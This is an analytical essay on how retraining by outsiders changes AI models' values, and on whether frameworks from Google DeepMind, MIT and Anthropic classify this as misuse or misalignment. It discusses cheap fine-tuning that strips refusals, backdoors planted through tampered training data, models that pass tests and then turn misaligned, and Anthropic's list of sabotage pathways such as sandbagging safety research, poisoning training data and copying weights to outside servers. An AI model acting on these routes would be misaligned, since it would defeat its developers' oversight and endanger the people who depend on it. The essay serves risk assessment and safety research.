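# When outsiders retrain an AI model: misuse, misalignment or neither

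## The argument from frozen weights and where third parties enter it

Value drift is a change in an AI model's values after its release. "Values" here means the stable tendencies that guide what a model pursues, refuses and favours, with no claim about inner experience. Value drift can look like a negligible risk if one considers only the developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), who usually leave a released model unchanged until they replace it with a new version. Companies, researchers, hobbyists and criminals also retrain models that someone else built, and some of the retrained copies behave quite differently from the originals. Some risk assessments classify such changes as misuse (a person deliberately does harm with the system), some classify them as misalignment (the system itself tends to act against its developer's intentions),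 and some leave them out.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Lawfare, a US outlet on law and security, divides a model's life into training, which encodes what the model learns in its weights, and later use, when those weights guide its responses. In most current systems, using the model does not change its weights. A chatbot may seem to remember a user's name because software around the model looks the name up and adds it to the input.

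Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers do a good deal of it themselves before release, in a stage called post-training, which shapes much of a model's character. Bhatia (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how models acquire their values during post-training, to inform developers' choice of data and training algorithms. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later adjusts the same weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that no barrier separates the weights that hold a model's skills from those that hold its safety training. So a person who only wants to teach a model medical vocabulary may also change what it refuses to do.

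### Three routes to a changed model

Outsiders have the widest access to models with open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and retrain. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) on the market in 2025 had open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts their usual lag behind the best closed models at only several months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compared developers, recorded that the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-235B-A22B were fully released with no safeguards against tampering.

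People use this freedom often. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of just four small open models. The derivatives it selected for closer study included models for writing code, models for screening harmful content, and models that someone had trained on harmful data or altered to stop refusing requests.

Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and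 sharing the copies they already have.

A developer that keeps its weights private may still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer uses the altered model without holding its weights. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early test of how much protection private weights give in this arrangement. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of 20 cents, overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Removing the safeguards of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, took similar money and effort. The researchers concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile closer to that of an open one. These models are old, and the price shouldn't be taken as current. Current services filter a customer's whole dataset before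 training, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) notes, while no such check applies to a downloaded model.

Theft is the remaining route. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do anything with them that a downloader can do with open weights. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of this. Theft still belongs on the list because it is the only route available when a developer neither releases weights nor sells fine-tuning.

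### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the frozen-weights argument goes like this:

1. A model's weights fix its values.
2. The developer does not change the weights during deployment, the period in which people use the model.
3. So the model's values do not drift during deployment.
4. So tests from before release also cover what happens after it.

People rarely state the argument outright, and those who state it most clearly do so in order to question it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative comes closest to the steps above, describing a life cycle in which developers train, freeze, evaluate and deploy a model. A government institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, which stays valid because people then use the same model that the institute tested.

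*In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates over its working life: benchmark results, a review by red-teamers (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each of these refers to one exact set of weights.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) raises the objection to its own thesis that a fixed system is safer, because testers can examine it exhaustively, catalogue its failures and work out the limits of its performance before anyone relies on it. The paper rejects this objection, arguing that the world changes around a fixed system, which then either gets worse or needs people to step in. That is a fair complaint about usefulness and safety over time, but it doesn't refute steps 1 to 3, because a model can become outdated without any change in its values.

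The name comes from Samuel Knoche, who wrote in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the prospect of models that keep learning while in use, that "many current alignment techniques assume frozen weights". Developers shape a model's behaviour during training and test it for failures before deployment, and after that, on his account, the model is static. Knoche worries that if a model's weights change as it works, its grasp of a concept such as deception or harm may shift, and a refusal that was reliable at release may no longer trigger once the model has learned to frame the same request differently. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* credited Knoche with the point and called it the "frozen weights assumption". Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) had made a similar observation, that many methods of evaluation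 and alignment presuppose a single static base model.

Some critics dispute step 1 instead. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* urges Anthropic to discuss how stable a model's motivations are over a whole deployment, "rather than implicitly assuming" that those at the start are representative. Its main near-term concern is that bad tendencies could spread between running copies of a model through shared text, without any change to the weights. Step 1 is therefore too strong, because what a model does depends on what it is reading as well as on its weights. Still, for a closed model with well-guarded weights and no fine-tuning service, the first three steps are a reasonable approximation. The deployer of such a model also controls all the points of access to it, as the UK AI Security Institute observes, and can add filters or withdraw it.

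### Which copies the second step describes

Step 2 concerns only what the developer does with the copies it holds. Step 3 is about "the model", which can mean the copy on the developer's servers or every copy in use anywhere. If it means the developer's copy, the conclusion follows and is fairly modest. Extending the conclusion to every copy requires the much stronger premise that nobody changes the weights, which can fail within hours of release for an open-weight model.

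In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write a system's response to an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, including its weights. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution depends only on the input. A copy retrained by a third party has a different *z*, which makes it a different model from the one the developer tested. The original's test report doesn't describe the copy, even if the copy is also frozen.

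Fine-tuning services make it harder to say whether the developer or an outsider changed the model. The customer's copy is altered and stored on the developer's own machines, but the alteration uses the customer's data and serves the customer's purposes. The developer can truthfully say that its released model is unchanged. It can also test the customer's copy or shut it down, which it can't do with a downloaded one.

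*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) weakens one possible defence of the argument, that a retrained copy is usually close enough to the original for the original's test results to carry over. The paper demonstrates language models that pass all the standard tests based on inputs and outputs and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless update. It also finds that larger models have more room for such a hidden flaw. Passing the tests therefore can't guarantee good behaviour after an update, but the paper doesn't establish how often ordinary models fail in this way.

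Another reply is that evaluators already allow for retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that current practice includes testing fine-tuned versions and versions without safety training, to imitate what a user's retraining might produce. Those tests help evaluators find out what a determined person could extract from a model, but they seem much less suited to predicting which tendencies a model picks up when a hospital or a law firm fine-tunes it for ordinary work.

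Critics of the argument from frozen weights mostly focus on models that adapt on their own, rather than on retraining by third parties. Knoche discusses models that would update their own weights, which he says no frontier model could do when he wrote. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by users because they are interested in continuous, automatic adaptation. Yet third-party retraining needs no research breakthrough, and thousands of retrained copies already exist.

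### Deliberate or accidental, harmful or harmless

According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe if malicious users deliberately interfere with it or if it accidentally loses its safety training. The same distinction between deliberate and accidental change applies to fine-tuning, but a second distinction is needed, between harmful and harmless retraining, since plenty of retraining does no harm. In the table, "deliberate" means that the person set out to change the model's values, whatever their motive.

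| | Harmful result | Harmless result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Deliberate change** | Someone trains a model to comply with dangerous requests | An institution adapts a model to its own standards |
| **Accidental change** | Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals | Fine-tuning leaves a model with an odd verbal habit |

The best-known changes by third parties are deliberate and harmful. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The motive for modifying a text model is harder to infer from the result, since a safety researcher may also want a copy that refuses nothing.

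*Thomson* (2026) is an example of deliberate retraining with a legitimate aim. It describes further training of an existing model for institutions that want control over their AI, including over what counts as good performance. It argues that testing such a model should establish what changed from the starting version as well as how capable the result is, because the model may have got worse in areas that the institution's own benchmarks don't measure. It therefore tests safety separately, with adversarial prompts unrelated to the model's new specialism.

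Retraining a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmless data such as mathematics and code, with one pass through the data, and measured how often they refused harmful requests across seven benchmarks. Of the 16 retrained copies, 15 refused less often than their originals. The largest drop was 64.5 percentage points, though the size varied a good deal with the model and the subject. The Stanford HAI article had reported the same kind of effect in 2023 with Alpaca, a popular and harmless training set.

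*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) offers a tentative analogy for why training a model on mathematics exercises weakens its refusals. A model that matches its developer's specification is in a very particular configuration, like a warm pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to undo such configurations. This would explain the direction of the effect but does not predict its size.

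A drop in refusals is also not yet a harm, and it isn't simple to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark and of the evaluator that scores the answers. Studies will disagree about whether some borderline copies are harmful, but probably not about a copy with a 64-point drop.

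Accidental, harmless changes understandably get little attention. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose training rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and which, as a side effect, began to bring up goblins more often. Training for one trait had changed another that nobody meant to change, and the same mechanism can change traits that matter.

### What the label decides

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm and how, and assessors use it to choose which risks to examine. Whether a retrained copy counts as misuse, misalignment or neither therefore determines which team handles the problem, what that team tests and which safeguards it builds.

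If retraining by outsiders is treated as misuse, the natural test is to play the attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The matching safeguards make tampering harder. The document highlights one that filters text about biological hazards out of the original training data. This made a model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities later than safeguards added after training did.

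That safeguard protects against dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't protect a model's values. Casper and colleagues review the research on filtering and conclude that it can create durable limits when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A developer could take every precaution against biological weapons that the misuse label suggests and still release a model whose refusals fail after someone fine-tunes it for a week on accounting data.

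The usual test for misalignment assesses the developer's own model before deployment and doesn't cover a copy that someone retrains the following month. Accidental harm by a third party therefore fits poorly under either misuse or misalignment. An assessor looking for attackers won't find one, because the person meant no harm, and the developer's own model hasn't changed. *SafeTune* recommends measuring drift in each copy that goes into use. The original developer can't do this for downloaded models, so the job falls to whoever did the retraining, who may not know that anything besides the accounting has changed.

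## Google DeepMind's risk areas: modification counted as use

The harm in the accounting firm example needs a label, though nobody intended it and it arose in a copy of a model whose developer changed nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, contains definitions detailed enough to test on such a case. The paper describes how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm is harm significant to humanity as a whole, and an accounting assistant with weak refusals falls far short of that. But the paper presents its four areas of risk as applying to harms from AI in general, so it is fair to apply them to smaller cases.

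### Four areas sorted by remedy

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
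| Mistakes | A short run of outputs causes harm, and the system doesn't know that it will | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and so on | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

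Shah and colleagues divide the areas by the safeguards each one needs. Stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI system, so they separate the two even where the harm would be the same. They say the list is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases, they would mostly combine the safeguards from each area.

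So the objection that a retrained copy fits two areas, or fits one awkwardly, is weak. A stronger objection would be that some harm from retraining gets no suitable safeguard. This could happen, because Shah and colleagues set mistakes and structural risks aside and work out detailed safeguards only for misuse and misalignment.

### Retraining as a way of using the system

In the paper's summary, misuse happens when a user "intentionally instructs" a system to do harm, which would leave out someone who retrains it. But the full definition covers anyone who intentionally uses the system to cause harm, with asking, modifying and deploying as examples of use. A person who retrains a downloaded model so that it will help with cyberattacks is therefore misusing it even before anyone sends it a request.

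The paper also discusses outsiders' fine-tuning in its parts about attackers. A developer can monitor users, restrict access and train a model to refuse harmful requests. A thief who has the weights can often undo such safeguards by fine-tuning, so Shah and colleagues want developers to guard the weights well. They also recommend testing for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that its safeguards don't restrict, with about as much extra fine-tuning, prompting and computing time as a motivated attacker would use. These tests estimate the most that a thief or a downloader could get out of the model. Like other tests of fine-tuned versions, they provide little evidence about a copy's tendencies.

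The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments back, distinguishes between intentional and unintentional loss of control over an AI system. Shah and colleagues count the intentional cases as misuse too, since they expect the right safeguards to resemble those against terrorists who want AI's help with weapons. Someone who deliberately retrains a model to resist human control would presumably also count as a misuser, even if the retrained model went on to act against people without further instructions.

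### Intrinsic reasons and the missing designer

Shah and colleagues say that a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm, but they define knowledge very broadly. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for what they call intrinsic reasons, and the "system designers" would not endorse those reasons. A factor is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means that it has to be present in the system, its training process or both. The model needn't be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it.

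Extrinsic reasons come from the model's surroundings. For example, if a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody has told it about, the joke is a mistake in the paper's sense.

Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons roughly into faulty training inputs, such as bad data or a badly designed reward, and flaws in the model's beliefs or goals with other causes. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can involve both. Human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, and the trained model may contain a component that infers the user's opinion and shifts the answer towards it.

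Fine-tuning data is an input to training, so the definition suits accidental retraining quite well. If fine-tuning on a month of invoices weakens a copy's refusals, the cause is in the copy's weights and the data that changed them. Shah and colleagues also treat misalignment as a property of the system. An assessor can judge misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, whereas judging misuse requires finding out who is using the system and for what. For a retrained copy, the assessor has to examine the copy, because the original may lack whatever causes the harm.

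But the "system designers" of a retrained copy could be the company that trained the original, the firm that fine-tuned it, or both. There is little such ambiguity when one company builds, trains and runs a model.

The paper uses "goal drift" for changes that arise while a model is in use, not for value drift caused by retraining. Shah and colleagues describe a model that reasons so powerfully that its picture of the world changes and its goals shift as a result. More generally, a model might learn so much from the text in front of it that the effects of its safety training disappear. In April 2025 they judged that models were still much too weak at this kind of learning, and they left the problem to future work while advising developers to keep watching for it. Their judgement doesn't depend on the weights being frozen, since this kind of drift could happen without any change to them. It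 also doesn't concern outsiders, whose retraining the paper covers only as misuse, which requires an intent to harm.

### The definitions applied to the four combinations

Retraining that does no harm falls outside all four areas, whether or not the retrainer meant to change the model's values. A model that has picked up a fondness for goblins isn't misaligned under the paper's definition if this harms nobody. A hospital that trains a model to discuss overdoses frankly with doctors isn't misusing it, even if the original developer dislikes it, because misuse requires an intention to cause harm as well as a conflict with the developer's wishes.

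Deliberate, harmful retraining is misuse, but it can also create a problem that looks like misalignment to later users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI safety standards, describes how someone can plant a specific and often malicious behaviour in a model by tampering with its fine-tuning data. Suppose the tamperer publishes the resulting copy and a small business installs it. The tamperer has misused the original model, but the business hasn't misused anything. From the business's point of view, the software behaves like a misaligned system, acting in ways its user never asked for. Protecting the business means searching the copy for hidden tendencies, which is a safeguard against misalignment. Shah and colleagues' advice to combine safeguards suits this case well.

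Retraining that causes harm by accident is harder to classify. It isn't misuse, because the retrainer doesn't intend harm. It isn't a mistake in the paper's sense either, because that requires the AI system, not the people training it, to be unaware of the harm. A single case is hardly a structural risk, since one firm could have prevented it by testing its copy, though thousands of firms that don't test because each assumes the original developer did might be one. That leaves misalignment, which raises the question of who counts as the designer.

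Often it makes no difference who counts as the designer. Neither the accounting firm nor the original developer would want the copy to explain how to poison someone, so a copy that does is misaligned by either's standard. The choice matters when the two disagree. For example, fine-tuning might happen to make a security company's model more willing to write attack code, which pleases the company because it tests its clients' defences. If some of that code then does harm, the copy is misaligned by the original developer's standard, but by the company's standard the harm must be explained by something other than misalignment, because the company welcomes the model's willingness.

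The choice also affects who has to act. Shah and colleagues' safeguards against misalignment begin with better supervision during training, partly with the help of other AI systems. Once the model is running, the company monitors it and limits its permissions, as it might with an employee it didn't trust. For a downloaded copy, the accounting firm has to do all of this.

Gipiškis and colleagues come close to naming the firm as the responsible party. They define a provider as an organisation that develops a general-purpose model or puts a product containing one on the market, and they count modifications at any stage of a model's life as development. But they also say that providers are distinguished mainly by not being the end users. An accounting firm that retrains a model for its own staff is both a developer in this sense and an end user. The EU AI Act has its own rule for when a modifier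 becomes a provider.

Basing the label on intention is awkward for another reason. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know when harmless data has weakened their model's safety features, and that malicious actors can easily exploit the same effect. An attacker and an accounting firm could therefore train on the same harmless data and end up with identical weights, and so identical behavior. Under the DeepMind definitions, only the attacker has misused the model.

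A model that no longer refuses harmful requests does little harm until somebody makes one, and that person is a misuser in the ordinary sense. An investigator might then record the incident as misuse and never look into the earlier retraining. Investigators are less likely to miss emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, because the retrained model can give harmful answers to harmless requests.

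### How the MIT repository codes retraining

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other frameworks and sorts them by one scheme. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents and had over 1,700 by December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Coders assign each risk to one of seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors. They also record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

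Some of the entries come from Gipiškis and colleagues, including one on how easily people can reconfigure general-purpose models. The original entry covers both intentional and unintentional reconfiguration, through changes to a model's weights or its inputs. Gipiškis and colleagues put it under the neutral heading of fine-tuning, and explained that their headings were meant as a search aid, not as a taxonomy. They wrote separate entries for harmful fine-tuning by bad actors and for harmless fine-tuning that degrades safety training.

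MIT's coders appear to have put the general entry under malicious actors. The evidence is the record *Fine-tuning related (Ease of reconfiguring GPAI models)* on PromptRiskDB, an outside website that reproduces the repository's codes. PromptRiskDB also has records for *Fine-tuning related (Harmful fine-tuning of open-weights models)* and *Fine-tuning related (Degrading safety training due to benign fine-tuning)*. It numbers the cyberattacks and weapons category 4.2, but the repository now uses 4.3, so the website may reproduce an older version, and MIT may have recoded the entries since.

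| Risk | Domain | Cause | Intent | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of reconfiguring general-purpose models | Malicious actors and misuse | Human | Other | After deployment |
| Harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models | Malicious actors and misuse | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| Loss of safety training through harmless fine-tuning | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |

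The reconfiguration entry has inconsistent codes. Its domain is malicious actors, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors", but its intent is "Other", which means that the entry specifies no clear intention. The probable reason is that coders have to choose the single most relevant domain for each risk, and they use "Other" for intent when a risk covers both intentional and unintentional cases. A risk that is partly malicious and partly accidental can then appear only under the malicious-actors domain, and someone who searches the database by domain for accidental changes will miss it.

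This flaw in one entry doesn't show that MIT treats all retraining as malicious. The coders put the accidental loss of safety training among system failures, where it seems to belong. The reconfiguration entry was also unclear before they coded it. Gipiškis and colleagues illustrate unintentional reconfiguration with unexpected inputs to a model rather than unexpected effects of training, so the entry may have little to do with accidental retraining.

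PromptRiskDB's *Fine-tuning related (Unexpected competence in fine-tuned versions of the upstream model)* covers the risk that a fine-tuned model gains abilities its original developer didn't foresee. Its timing code is "before deployment", although the entry describes companies that adapt a model someone else has already built. A code for after deployment would also be defensible, because the retraining happens after the original model is deployed but before the fine-tuned copy is. The repository's description of misaligned behaviour, which people may introduce "during design and development", is ambiguous in the same way. Whether that phrase covers a firm's fine-tuning depends on whether the firm counts as a designer.

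### The argument over misuse and accident

Researchers argued about such categories well before DeepMind published its own. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a common way to sort AI disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI system wanted it and its human creators didn't. In an accident, the people in power didn't want it, but it happened through error.

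Grace then described a case that fits all of these. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will decide whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if this continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles while expecting a climate catastrophe. Eventually the systems pour all the resources in the universe into the nominal success of certain companies. The AI systems' strange values shape this outcome, but it happens only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, and the technology's makers or legislators may have left the choice to Bob by accident. Grace concluded that outcomes result from interacting choices, so it doesn't always make sense to trace them to one party's values.

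Several parties similarly shape the behaviour of a retrained copy. The original developer gave the copy most of its tendencies, the retrainer altered some of them, and a user's request brings one of them out, so there may be no single answer to whose values the harm expresses. The accounting firm differs from Bob, though, because it doesn't know what it is giving up. A firm that knows fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and still doesn't test its copy, is much more like him.

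In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger argued that the usual terms don't fit such a firm well. He was writing about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable, and he expected reckless and negligent deployment to be normal without regulation. In his view, calling a disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He considered most of the danger structural, like climate change, and objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. In a comment on the post, Seb Farquhar suggested that negligent but unintended disasters would fall between the two.

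Several other commenters disagreed about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes couldn't see how it absolves anyone, since a driver who shuts his eyes on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is clearly to blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought the word tends to assign blame when people talk about products, as with the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. He thought "structural" was the word that implied no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger granted this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

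The quarrel about connotations reflects a disagreement about whether the underlying distinction is useful. Byrnes defended the distinction between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. He needed it partly for teaching, because newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe would involve people using AI to kill on purpose. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy. If two countries at war both used AI systems that followed orders, and humanity died in the crossfire, he wouldn't necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

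Krueger answered that intentions are best seen as incomplete specifications, which makes even Byrnes's distinction less clear than it looks. This seems right for retrained copies. The original developer probably never considered how the model should behave after being retrained on a month of invoices, and the accounting firm never considered how it should respond to questions about poison. In clear cases, it is obvious what each would have said if asked, but neither had an actual intention that the copy could violate.

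Rob Bensinger called the concepts "very natural" and proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator using AI but fails to make the system do what he wants, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because the man's wishes have no effect on what happens. By the same rule, a criminal who retrains a model for fraud and loses control of it has had an accident. Shah and colleagues would still call the retraining misuse, and might also call the result misalignment. Bensinger also preferred to focus on the AI system's properties rather than the developer's psychology. A researcher who looks inward and finds no negligent-feeling thoughts, as the accounting firm would, may decide that there is little risk.

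A commenter called zeshen argued that the distinction helps with choosing safeguards and compared AI with guns, saying that better safety protocols can stop someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, school shootings call for better laws and security, and wars call for better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is not much like guns, but conceded that the distinction might be useful in very limited contexts.

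Two years later, Shah and colleagues used much the same reasoning to group their four areas by remedy. It works fairly well for retraining, because guarding the weights and screening out malicious customers won't prevent a careless firm's mistakes, and advice to test every copy won't stop a criminal. The comparison with guns is weaker when one act of retraining needs several remedies. If a firm carelessly weakens a copy's refusals and a criminal then exploits this, the firm should have tested the copy and someone should also have been watching for the criminal.

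### Three tests for a retrained copy

These definitions and disputes mix three questions that are better asked separately: who intended the harm, whose values the system acts on, and who controlled the change to its weights.

Shah and colleagues use intention to decide what counts as misuse, as does the MIT AI Risk Repository. The definitions that Grace criticised are based on whose values the outcome satisfies. The idea of intrinsic reasons is related, since it compares what drives the system with what its designers would endorse. Control gets less attention, although MIT's codes for cause and timing touch on it. Krueger's complaint about negligence also depends on control, because people can only be negligent about something they could have prevented.

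| Case | Who intended the harm? | Whose values does the copy act on? | Who controlled the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal retrains a model to help with cyberattacks | The criminal | The criminal's | The criminal |
| A tamperer plants a hidden behaviour in a copy that others use in good faith | The tamperer | The tamperer's, against the users' wishes | The tamperer |
| A firm's harmless data weakens a copy's refusals, and a customer exploits this | The customer | Those of whoever makes the request | The firm |
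| A firm's harmless data produces a copy that volunteers harmful advice | Nobody | No person's | The firm |
| The same thing happens through a developer's fine-tuning service | Nobody | No person's | The firm and the developer together |

The three tests give the same result for the criminal, which is probably why that case seems so easy to classify. They give different results when the person who changed the model meant no harm. Asking who intended harm then identifies either the customer who exploited the weak refusals or nobody, and in neither case the firm.

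An assessor who asks about values examines how the copy behaves, which does not require knowing anyone's motives. Two identical copies should therefore get the same verdict, regardless of who made them. But if nobody intended the copy's behaviour, the question of whose values it reflects may have no answer. It then makes more sense to ask whether the behaviour departs from what the firm and the original developer would each accept.

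Control is probably the easiest of the three to establish, since it depends on who chose the data and ran the training. Those people could also have tested the copy before using it. But control can be partial. The developer of an open-weight model can't choose a firm's training data, but it chose to publish the weights and could have warned firms that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Gipiškis and colleagues listed that effect as a source of risk in 2024. Krueger's reply to Byrnes, that a known side effect is not an accident, could therefore apply to a developer that publishes weights today without such a warning.

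## Anthropic's risk reports: tampering before and after release

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, keeps its weights private, so it has more control over its models than a developer that publishes weights. It lets some customers fine-tune, but as of February 2026 the strongest model any of them had fine-tuned was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable products. If the argument from frozen weights works for any developer, it should work for Anthropic.

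Four of the company's reports show how far it relies on that argument. Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 in a pilot completed in October 2025. The February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covered all of the company's models but concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to a small set of customers. The next *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) came in August.

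### Nine pathways to a catastrophe

The pilot covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic left out threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". This exclusion resembles Google DeepMind's distinction between misuse and misalignment. It rules out cases where a thief retrains Claude to do harm, but not cases where a customer makes Claude worse by accident. Whether the pilot covers those accidents therefore depends on which pathways to harm Anthropic chose to examine.

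| What Claude might do | Where | Kept in later reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Anthropic | February and April 2026 |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Anthropic | February and April 2026 |
| Hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Anthropic | February and April 2026 |
| Poison the training data of later models | Anthropic | February and April 2026 |
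| Leak the company's secrets | Anthropic | Neither |
| Copy model weights to an outside server and operate there | Anthropic, then elsewhere | February and April 2026 |
| Run unsupervised on the company's computers | Anthropic | February and April 2026 |
| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Other developers | February 2026 |
| Slant the information that reaches important officials | Major governments | February 2026 |

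None of these begins with an outsider changing Claude's weights.

Anthropic concentrated on its own use of Claude because it expected a substantial share of the total risk to come from there. Its staff are likely to give new models powerful access before anyone else does, it has computing power that would be useful to a misbehaving model, and sabotage at Anthropic could affect how later AI systems turn out. It thought governments accounted for most of the remaining risk. Anthropic conceded that it is less able to measure risks at other customers, who can connect Claude to any tools without explaining what those tools control, but said this wasn't a major reason for setting those risks aside.

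For each pathway, Anthropic considered how often and how skilfully Claude would have to misbehave, and what obstacles it would face. One obstacle Anthropic cited was that Claude has no inclination to do such things. It rated this as a moderate or strong reason for reassurance on all nine pathways, and as largely sufficient by itself for governments. But its evidence came from tests of the Claude it had trained, so a ministry that used a retrained copy would lose most of that reassurance.

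Anthropic later shortened the list of nine pathways. It removed leaks first, although in the pilot it had called them the least well guarded against, as well as the furthest from direct catastrophe. In April it dropped the two pathways outside the company because so few customers could use Mythos Preview. It also excluded "honest mistakes" by the model and intentional misuse. In February it had still included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

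### Evidence from behaviour after release

Tests before release can miss things, so Anthropic also looked at how its models behave after release. For the pilot, Anthropic mostly ignored evidence from Opus 4's own release, because it wanted an argument that would also apply to new models, which have no such record. It relied more on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose behaviour hadn't changed in any major safety-relevant way between internal testing, use by staff and use by customers. Anthropic reasoned that a model that only pretended to behave well in tests would probably have behaved differently afterwards. Sonnet 3.7 apparently hadn't been pretending, which gave the company some hope that Opus 4, which was trained similarly, wasn't either.

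It made an exception for new tests of Opus 4 after the release. These mostly agreed with the earlier ones, but also showed that in long conversations the model tended to encourage simulated users who had serious delusions. Anthropic found this worrying but didn't think it was relevant to sabotage.

This evidence supports the claim that a model's values don't drift during deployment, at least for the copies that Anthropic runs. Those copies had the same weights throughout, so the company was checking whether one model behaves differently in new surroundings. Sonnet 3.7's good record therefore isn't evidence about a copy with different weights.

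Anthropic recognised this limit at the end of the pilot, when it listed events that would cast doubt on the conclusions. The first was the wide deployment of a newly fine-tuned model without another audit. Anthropic explained that even small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's alignment. It exempted only very small patches that use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment.

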